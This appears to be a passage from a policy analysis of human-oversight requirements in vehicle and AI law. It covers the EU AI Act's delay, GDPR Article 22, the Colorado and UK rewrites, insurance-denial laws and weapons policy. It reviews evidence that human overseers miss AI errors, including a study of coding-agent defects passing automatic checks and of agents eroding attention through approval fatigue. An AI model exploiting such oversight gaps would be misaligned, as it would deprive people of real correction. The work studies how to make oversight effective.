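Aviation also has a much better safety record than road traffic. A robotaxi company can argue that human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year and that its cars will reduce those deaths. Airliners flown by two pilots already have very few fatal crashes, so an aircraft manufacturer can offer lower costs but much less improvement in safety.

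### What the lasting requirements had in common

Which side has the burden of proof is a better predictor of whether a human requirement lasts than the quality of the evidence. Railroads and aircraft makers must show that a smaller crew would be as safe before they can remove a crew member. The side that needs a new law has a similar burden, as companies found in New York and the Teamsters found in California.

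Who can remove the rule also matters. Arizona's governor could end the state's requirement with an order, and FMCSA and California's DMV could act by regulation or waiver. Legislatures have usually been harder to persuade, though Florida's acted quickly. Agencies are not always the easier route, as Washington's missing permit showed.

Organized workers helped preserve human requirements for jobs they already did. Train crews, pilots and ride-hail drivers had incomes to defend. Robotaxi safety drivers were few and held jobs that their employers intended to eliminate, so no comparable group fought to keep the test driver requirement in 2018. The Teamsters' defeats in California show that a strong union is not enough when a governor wants the industry in the state.

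A human requirement probably needs these defenses more when it costs more to meet and when governments compete for the companies it covers. States can compete for robotaxi companies more easily than for railroads, and a cheap requirement such as California's emergency hotline needs little defense.

These conclusions rest on a small and unrepresentative sample. Most of the cases are American, and they came to notice through disputes, so rules that nobody challenged are missing. The cases are also not independent, since Waymo appears in many of them and states copied one another's laws. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, more than twice the number of rows in the comparison table, so there are too few cases to tell how much each factor contributed.

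Some of the rules have also had much longer to fail than others. Europe's two-pilot requirement has outlasted a formal request from manufacturers. The federal train-crew rule is only two years old, and New York and Washington have each turned away one major proposal in 2026. Some requirements may have lasted only because they have faced few attempts to remove them.

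## Human oversight rules in AI law

Outside transport, most human-in-the-loop requirements give people a task such as checking a recommendation or hearing a complaint, which is a smaller job than driving a train or flying a plane. Lawmakers wrote most of these requirements within the past ten years and have already delayed, narrowed or replaced several.

| Rule | What a person must do or be able to do | Status by December 2026 | Main pressure |
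|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand, override and stop high-risk systems | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028, with a narrower reach | Large European companies |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Reconsider certain fully automated decisions | Kept so far | European Commission, for loosening it |
| Britain's equivalent | Reconsider a decision when someone asks | Narrowed | British government |
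| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Hear appeals against automated decisions | Delayed, then repealed and replaced | Industry and the federal government |
| State health insurance laws | Decide whether to deny care | Kept, and adopted by more states | Doctors' groups, for the laws |
| California's workplace bill | Review automated dismissals | Vetoed in 2025, reintroduced in 2026 | Unions for, business groups against |
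| US Defense Department directive | Exercise judgment over the use of force | Kept in the 2023 revision | Little public pressure to drop it |

### What the EU's overseer must be able to do

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the broadest of these duties. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices and lifts, that are covered by EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organization that uses it the deployer.

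Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. They must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people who oversee the system must then be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions
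- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Suppose an employer uses a system that ranks job applicants. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make oversight possible, so the recruiter must be able to understand what a low rank means, question it and shortlist the applicant anyway. But the article does not require the recruiter to look at every low-ranked applicant, much as the American brake standard requires a pedal without requiring anyone to press it.

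The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The article also leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources, and neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee. An employer could make one recruiter responsible for 50 applications a day or 50,000, as long as it could still claim that the oversight was effective.

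Article 14 sets a minimum number of human reviewers in only one situation. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are probably the main users of such systems, so the exception could cover most matches.

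### Why the EU postponed the duties

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It took effect six days before the first deadline, so no company has yet had to comply with Article 14.

The amendment did not change the text of Article 14, but it did change which systems the article will reach:

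- AI in machinery moves out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.
- For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15, which include the oversight article, where product law already gives equal protection.
- A system already on the market when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly.
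- AI meant only for convenience, efficiency or performance does not count as serving a safety function, so fewer product components should qualify as high-risk.

The allowance for existing systems may matter most. A company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged to private employers for years without designing it for human oversight, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to comply. This gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline and avoid changing their design afterward, although most AI developers change their products too often to benefit for long.

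The amendment also softened a general duty on staff training. Companies must now take measures to support AI knowledge among staff who work with it, but they no longer have to ensure that those staff reach a sufficient level or guarantee any particular one. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems.

The official reason for the delay was that standards bodies were late in producing the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that would check. This is a fairly good reason, because "effectively overseen" is vague and a provider without a standard has to guess which interface would satisfy it. But the lack of readiness does not explain the lasting changes. For machinery, the amendment's stated reason is that two sets of rules might overlap.

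In July 2025, well before the first deadline, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, had requested a "two-year clock-stop", Euronews (2025) reported. They argued that the rules threatened Europe's ability to use AI "at the scale required by global competition", according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Vice President JD Vance had criticized the EU's regulation as excessive that February. The companies got delays of 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products.

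Cost and readiness explain the delay better than safety does. The amendment's stated reasons include no evidence that high-risk systems needed less oversight than before, and they describe the changes as preserving the existing level of protection.

In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some obligations, such as transparency, and to keep any delay short. In an *Open Letter* (2026) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, 41 organizations and experts called for rejecting the amendment entirely. After negotiators reached a deal on May 7, Amnesty International complained in *EU* that it "emboldens industry lobbying". The European Parliament approved the deal in June, and in *AI Act* (2026) presented it as helping companies while leaving the law's main provisions in place.

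AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objected to the treatment of machinery. An AI system built into a factory machine can set a worker's pace and allocate tasks as well as cause injuries, but machinery law was written to prevent injuries. The Commission could address this when it writes the new machinery requirements, because the amendment requires it to reflect the Act's rules, including those on human oversight. If it copies only the rules on physical safety, the worker will have a stop button, but there may be nobody with the authority to overrule the pace the system sets.

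### Decisions that software makes alone

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions.

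The word "solely" gives organizations a way to avoid the rule. A bank can have an employee review the software's output and argue that a human made the decision. The EU's highest court limited this argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides.

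In November 2025, as part of a wider package on data law, the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception for automated decisions even if a human could have made the same decision. Digital rights groups objected, and member states seem to have listened. An early draft of their joint position appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the package in October. Parliament expected to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), so the text could still change. For now, Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

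Britain kept the same article after leaving the EU, but the government replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to make automation easier for businesses and public services. Since February 2026, organizations there have been allowed to make most significant decisions by software alone, without needing a contract, a specific law or consent. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions mostly still apply to sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which should make it harder to avoid the safeguards by adding a token human.

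Britain thus moved the human from before the decision to after a complaint, which makes oversight much cheaper. Let *w* be a reviewer's hourly wage, *t* the hours one review takes and *q* the share of decisions that a person reviews. The cost per decision is

*C* = *w* × *t* × *q*

If a lender turns down 10,000 applicants and a $25-an-hour employee spends 15 minutes reviewing each rejection, *q* is 1 and the reviews cost $62,500. If the lender reviews rejections only on request and 4% of the applicants ask, the cost falls to $2,500. A robotaxi company saves money in the same way when one remote assistant serves 25 cars. But the lender's cost now depends on how many applicants know about their right to a review and bother to use it, so a lender can save money by making the request tedious.

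### Colorado's right to a human

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the United States in May 2024. It gave people a right to appeal when an AI system contributed substantially to a decision against them on matters such as jobs, housing, loans or insurance. The appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible", unless a delay would endanger the person or an appeal was otherwise not in their interest.

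Nobody used that right, because the law never took effect. The legislature postponed its start date from February 2026 to June 30, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. Lawmakers had introduced the bill two weeks earlier, Proskauer noted, and both chambers had passed it by May 9. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that the bill had broad support from both parties. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

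DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the required impact assessments. The new law keeps a right to human review and in one respect improves it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and be trained to review it. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, know the main factors behind the system's output and "not default to the system output". The last condition is stricter than Article 14, which only requires that an overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias.

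But a company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the 2024 wording, a company refusing a review would have had to argue that it was technically impossible, which is rarely true, since a person can nearly always read a file. Now it can argue that the review costs too much. Suppose a lender refuses a $300 loan that would have earned it $10. A half-hour review at $25 an hour would cost $12.50, more than the loan would have earned. The right may therefore be weakest for small decisions, which matter most to people with little money.

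The state's attorney general must write rules on the new rights by January 1, 2027, and those rules could limit this argument. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a company that interprets "commercially reasonable" loosely faces less risk than it would if thousands of rejected applicants could sue.

Industry had criticized the 2024 law from the start for its breadth, burden on businesses and unclear demands, according to Byte Back (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also connects the rewrite to the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and to the EU's agreement to delay its own Act. The EU agreement can't have prompted the bill, because negotiators reached it six days after the bill was introduced, though the proposal behind it had been public since the previous November. Polis, who had vetoed the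 bill requiring drivers in automated trucks a year earlier, signed the new law, which retains a human role but makes how often a human is involved depend on cost.

### Doctors and insurance denials

American states have most clearly insisted on a human decision in health insurance. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Arizona's requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally and use independent judgment. Arizona and Texas therefore require a clinician's involvement before an insurer can refuse treatment, even though both states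 allow cars to drive with no one inside.

These laws were easier to pass than a driver requirement. Insurers already employed doctors to review denials, so the laws mostly protected an existing arrangement. Software can still approve claims, and most claims are approved. An insurer also cannot easily move its patients to another state. Doctors, like pilots, had professional authority to defend.

The requirement is still vulnerable to pressure to shorten each review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that pace, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of a doctor's time, or $10,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours and cost $5 million. If a law names the decision-maker but sets no standard for the review,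 the insurer has a strong reason to keep its cost near $10,000. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment addresses this if regulators check that insurers comply.

State insurance laws also don't apply to many patients' health plans. Large employers often pay their workers' medical costs directly and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. A 1974 federal law, ERISA, generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules, and such plans cover most American workers who get health coverage through their jobs.

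### Automated dismissal in California

California's legislature tried to give workers a similar protection in 2025. Senate Bill 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker or deactivate a gig worker's account. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have had to review its output along with other evidence, such as managers' evaluations. Unions backed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition.

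Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the concern about unchecked automation but objected that the bill imposed broad restrictions and notice requirements even on businesses using harmless tools. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, reintroduced the idea in 2026 as Senate Bill 947. The objection to the notices had some merit, since the bill covered much more than dismissal. But it was a weaker reason to reject the human review, which would have taken an employer perhaps an hour or two per dismissal.

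Newsom also pointed to new rules from the state's privacy agency. From January 2027, these will in many cases let people opt out of automated decisions about employment and other important matters. A company can often avoid the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who has the power to change the result. The agency had planned to cover software that substantially helps a human decide, but after objections from business and a letter from Newsom, it limited the rules to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules therefore don't cover an employer whose manager genuinely considers the software's advice, which is a reasonable exclusion.

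### Human judgment over weapons

The US Defense Department's 2012 rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that the weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept that phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023.

The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. It does not require anyone to approve each shot, though people often describe it as a human-in-the-loop requirement. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon. That is closer to choosing the district in which a robotaxi may operate than to sitting behind its wheel.

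A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense may waive that review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy and not a statute, a defense secretary could rewrite it, though a law passed in 2023 would require telling Congress afterwards. Its wording has lasted partly because it is flexible enough to allow weapons that need very little human involvement.

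Diplomatic statements have used stronger language. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account of the talks was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

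Bessent's version, taken literally, could be stricter than the American directive, because a weapon that picks its own targets makes military decisions after its operator has activated it. But both governments would probably say that the person who activated the weapon was involved in those decisions. Neither can easily inspect the other's software to check how much the human does, and each would fear being slower in combat if it alone kept a human in the loop.

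### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The federal government also threatens state AI laws, as it does state driver requirements. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticized Colorado's by name. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Colorado's legislature replaced its law five months later.

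Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a narrower draft in June 2026. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Laws on the use or deployment of AI would have stayed in force. States could probably have kept their rules on insurance denials and human review under that wording, because those rules bind the insurer or employer that uses a system. Colorado's requirement that developers give customers instructions for human review would have been easier to challenge.

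Safety groups still opposed the draft. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that it would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. By early December 2026, Trahan had a revised bill of her own. It was one of three major congressional proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law.

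## What the vehicle record predicts for AI oversight rules

Human-in-the-loop requirements in AI law are too new to have much of a record, but the vehicle cases offer some guidance on which requirements are likely to last. The cases are also relevant to the broader claim that competition will eventually push people out of most important decisions.

### The argument that competition removes people

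Kulveit and colleagues made that claim in 2025, calling it "gradual disempowerment". Companies and governments have had a reason to serve people's interests because they have so far needed people to do the work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, an organization that keeps people in its decisions will fall behind one that doesn't. Managers and officials therefore hand over more decisions to AI, even if none of them wants people in general to lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the claim as institutions slowly ceasing to serve human interests, in a process that is effectively irreversible.

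A law requiring a human in the loop could in principle stop this, because a rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of dropping the human. But the law applies only within its own jurisdiction, and Arizona and Florida competed for companies by requiring less than other states.

Jedlička objects that the argument describes a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that it includes feedback that speeds the process up but none, such as political conflict, that slows it down. The vehicle record partly supports him, since unions and drivers organized and helped to stop driverless service in New York and Washington. But in California and Colorado, opponents needed new laws on trucks and failed to get them.

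An online essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are also people. On this view, competition concentrates power without disempowering everyone. That fits the vehicle cases, where the driver loses the wage and companies and their customers keep the money.

The essay also argues that people can respond to gradual problems as they appear, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good. Waiting is risky, though, because companies and legislatures can make a human requirement harder to restore, as Arizona did in 2021. The second argument is stronger, because a human requirement can do harm where software decides better alone. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers want to require humans despite significant evidence that automation works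 well in fields such as health care and transport.

### Six predictions

The general argument is hard to test, because its supporters can say that any surviving requirement will be dropped later. The predictions below are narrower, and each could be proven wrong by the end of 2030.

| Prediction | Condition | What would refute it | AI laws so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that take a person's time for every decision fall first | Software could make the decision alone, and volume is growing | Lawmakers keep these duties, with real review, and repeal lighter ones | Mixed |
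| Duties to be reachable or to review on request last longest | One person can serve many cases | Lawmakers repeal them but keep case-by-case review | Mostly right |
| Duties justified only by safety weaken as performance data arrive | Independent data show that the software does as well without a person | The duties last years after such data, or fall equally often without it | Untested |
| Duties justified by a right to be heard outlast safety duties | Both cost about the same | Lawmakers repeal the right to be heard first | Right, but cost could explain it |
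| Duties an agency can waive go before duties only a legislature can repeal | Companies object to both equally | Legislatures act sooner and more often than agencies | Mostly wrong |
| Organized workers delay repeal | The workers already do the job in question | Lawmakers quickly repeal duties that such workers defend | Right for doctors |

Britain's experience supports the prediction about case-by-case duties, because Britain moved human involvement from before most decisions to after a complaint. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all industry interviewees described human approval as today's default, but many expected a similar shift, with people stepping back to supervise as confidence grew. One, from the energy industry, spoke of how to "incrementally release the human".

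In health insurance, by contrast, nine states had laws on AI and prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment) by April 2026, and several of those states let only a clinician issue a denial, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI's New Role in Prior Authorizations*. These laws may be spreading partly because they can cost insurers very little if a clinician spends only seconds on each case.

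Lighter duties have mostly lasted. Britain and Colorado kept human review on request when they rewrote their laws, although Colorado now lets companies refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable. The EU's staff-training duty is a small counterexample, because lawmakers softened it even though it was fairly cheap to meet.

The vehicle record gives little support to the prediction about safety data. States dropped the requirement for a human driver before the data existed, and New York still kept its requirement once the data was available. Medicine may be a better test. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. If larger trials produce the same result, a rule that requires a doctor only for accuracy will be hard to defend. So far, however, lawmakers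 have weakened AI rules without citing performance data.

A right to be heard has a different justification, because a rejected applicant may want to explain their situation to a person even if the software is accurate. Better software doesn't remove that reason. But hardly any vehicle rule rested on such a right, so the prediction that it will survive comes from reasoning and not from the vehicle record. The AI laws don't provide good evidence for it yet either, because the rights that survived were also cheap to provide, which may be why they survived. A better test would be whether a more expensive right, such as human review of every automated dismissal, also survives.

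Several cases contradict the prediction about agencies, and one supports it. Colorado's legislature passed a replacement for the state's AI law about two weeks after the bill was introduced, while the Defense Department has kept its wording on human judgment over weapons since 2012, even though a secretary could rewrite it. The supporting case is California's privacy agency, which narrowed its draft rules under pressure.

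One reason may be that legislatures move slowly when someone would lose an existing protection. The EU and Colorado changed their duties before those duties took effect, so nobody had yet relied on them. This suggests that a human requirement is most vulnerable between its passage and the day it takes effect. That prediction will have failed if the EU's oversight duties begin in December 2027 and lawmakers repeal them within three years.

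Doctors supported the insurance laws and already did the work the laws protect. Unions also backed California's bill on automated dismissals, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The insurance laws could face a harder test in Congress. The Trump administration has proposed overriding "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving states some power to protect consumers, and KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) leaves open whether the insurance laws would survive.

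### Do required overseers catch errors?

A legal requirement for human oversight can stay in force and still protect nobody if the human doesn't notice mistakes. Green (2021) examined 41 laws and policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasized human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. He concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. He also warned that the policies create a false sense of security and make vendors and officials less accountable for harm.

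In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) attribute part of the problem to a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a weakness in the software without asking how the two will work together. The Tempe crash is a good example, since Uber's software relied on a driver who had little reason to expect it to fail.

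Newer experiments show how convincing a wrong output can be. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). When they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

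Participants were more careful after a visible failure, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed openly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small. Lawmakers can draw a clearer lesson from the result on confidence. A reviewer's signed statement that they checked the output carefully is weak evidence that they found its errors.

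Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product might be wrong much less often, but rarer errors could also be harder to catch.

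In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were also less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. Better displays may not be enough to fix oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display that helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

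Some evidence suggests that people don't always defer to AI. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics, where a statistical test could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. That suggests the doctors weren't copying its assessments, though it doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

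Green's conclusion therefore seems too broad for experts who have time and a reason to care, but about right for reviewers who approve a long queue of mostly correct outputs. Companies have a commercial reason to create the queue-approval kind of job. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, evidence or authority to disagree.

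### Insurance denials at 3,000 an hour

Doctors at Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. According to ProPublica, they signed off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files, a description Cigna called incorrect. The software involved was a simple matching program, so the problem of cursory human review is older than modern AI.

Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health program for older people, shows what this pace would mean on a national scale. Its insurers denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorization in 2024, in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Federal rules require a health professional to review denials based on medical necessity. There is no evidence that these insurers work at Cigna's pace, but the rule would cost very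 different amounts at different speeds, here with an assumed $100 an hour for the reviewer:

| Cases per reviewer-hour | Time per case | Reviewer hours | Cost | Cost per denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.2 seconds | 1,367 | $137,000 | 3 cents |
| 60 | 1 minute | 68,300 | $6.8 million | $1.67 |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 683,000 | $68 million | $16.67 |

At the fastest pace, one person working full-time could review the whole country's denials in about eight months. At ten minutes per denial, the job would take about 340 people. Employing them would cost roughly $2 per year for each of the 33 million members, so proper review is affordable.

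Patients appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000. Some of these reversals may reflect missing paperwork rather than a bad decision. But if one in ten of the denials that nobody appealed was also wrong, another 363,000 wrong denials stayed in place.

The number of errors that a review catches is

*B* = *N* × *e* × *d*

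where *N* is the number of cases, *e* the share that are wrong and *d* the chance that the reviewer notices. Most human requirements fix *N*, by saying which cases need a person, and leave *d* to the company. With the figures above, *e* is about 18%. If reviewers caught 39% of the errors, the rate in the coding experiment, they would correct about 290,000 denials a year. If they caught 1%, they would correct about 7,400, and the insurer would comply with a bare review requirement either way.

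The insurer's main reason to prefer the lower figure is the treatment it must pay for when its human overseer does a good job, rather than the overseer's wages. If the average treatment costs $2,000 and patients would have won half of the 290,000 cases on appeal anyway, catching the other half would cost insurers $290 million in treatment, about four times what they would spend on the reviewers.

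### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

That conflict of interest is one large difference from self-driving cars. A robotaxi company has its own reasons to want competent remote assistants, but an insurer may gain by wrongly refusing a treatment, and a lender may gain by using a crude but cheap test. Commercial pressure could therefore reduce AI oversight duties to a formality faster than it weakened remote assistance for vehicles.

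AI harms are also harder to count. Police, insurers and hospitals record crashes, so IIHS could check Waymo's safety claims. A job applicant whom software wrongly ranked 400th usually never finds out, and nobody knows how that applicant would have performed. A company therefore can't prove that its hiring software is safe without human review, nor can a union prove the opposite. Whether a review requirement survives will depend even more on who has the burden of proof.

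Self-driving cars need permission in each place they operate, and local officials have a reason to act when one blocks an ambulance. Software can serve a whole continent from one office, and its mistakes are scattered among people who don't know one another, so a human-in-the-loop requirement for it will probably have fewer local defenders. But a law can still cover companies abroad if it applies based on where the affected people are. EU data protection law, for example, covers many decisions about people in Europe wherever the company is based.

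Speed may be the most serious difference. A remote assistant can serve many cars because each one rarely needs help. But a single AI agent, software that carries out a long series of steps on its own, can need several people to check its work. If an agent acts every ten seconds and a careful check takes a minute, checking every action would take six people. At the earlier illustrative wage of $25 an hour, that is $150 for each hour the agent runs, six times the cost of a driver in a car. No company would pay this for ordinary work, so a law that required it would amount to a ban or, more likely, lead people to approve actions without properly checking them.

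*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how AI agents already weaken human oversight. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Relying on agents also erodes the skills users need to judge the work. Most of the evidence on oversight still comes from artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions, so it is unclear how quickly this happens at work.

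### Designing a requirement that can last

Vehicle law has tried several designs that AI law could copy:

| Design | Vehicle example | Possible AI version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Arkansas's six-month driver rule | Human review of every decision in a system's first year | Ends even if the system performs badly |
| Staged permit | California's test miles | Full review until the system passes an audit of 10,000 decisions | Can measure volume instead of quality |
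| Power to restore the human | California DMV's orders since April 2026 | A regulator orders an insurer back to full review | The trained people may be gone |
| Staffing minimum | China's one officer per three taxis | At most six denials per reviewer-hour | Time spent is not the same as attention |
| Outcome standard | Britain's "careful and competent" driver | A limit on wrong denials in an independent sample | Someone must be able to judge the outcome |

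Of these, an expiry date gives the weakest protection. A fixed review date, as in California's AB 33, is safer because the human requirement stays in force until lawmakers vote to change it.

Staged permits are better if the stage tests something difficult. Finding no serious errors in 10,000 decisions rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about three in 10,000, by the formula used earlier for truck mileage. Among 4.1 million denials, that rate could still mean 1,230 serious errors a year. The audit would also need independent experts to find the errors, since counting complaints would miss most of them.

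A regulator's power to bring back human oversight is useful only while people can still do the job. Such an order would do little for a Zoox, which has no steering wheel, or for an insurer that dismissed its medical reviewers five years ago. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to keep their skills, and a regulator could require both as a condition of reducing routine review.

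Staffing minimums are easy to check from computer records and would rule out 3,000 denials an hour. In the coding experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing the defect probably accounts for part of that gap, so requiring everyone to spend 11 minutes might not help much. Like a fixed supervision ratio, a minimum would also cost companies more as the software improves, which makes it a likely target for repeal.

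Outcome standards avoid that problem, because a company can drop the human once its results are good enough. They would also address Lobel's concern about forcing people into systems that work better without them. For insurance, a regulator could have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials, including ones nobody appealed. Current rules fall well short of this. In a law review note on Medicare Advantage, Ziegler (2026) criticized an overemphasis on procedure before the decision and a lack of enforcement afterwards.

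Regulators could also test the overseer directly, much as *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes with its "explicit tests of reviewing power". An insurer could slip 100 invented cases with known errors into its reviewers' queues. If the reviewers caught 80, the true rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%. At ten minutes a case, this would take 17 hours and cost about $1,700. Regular tests might also improve the reviews, since people seem to pay more attention just after they see a failure, but the evidence for this is thin. The reviewers should also see the patient's file before the software's recommendation. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) go further and want professionals to assess complex requests without any AI summary that recommends a denial.

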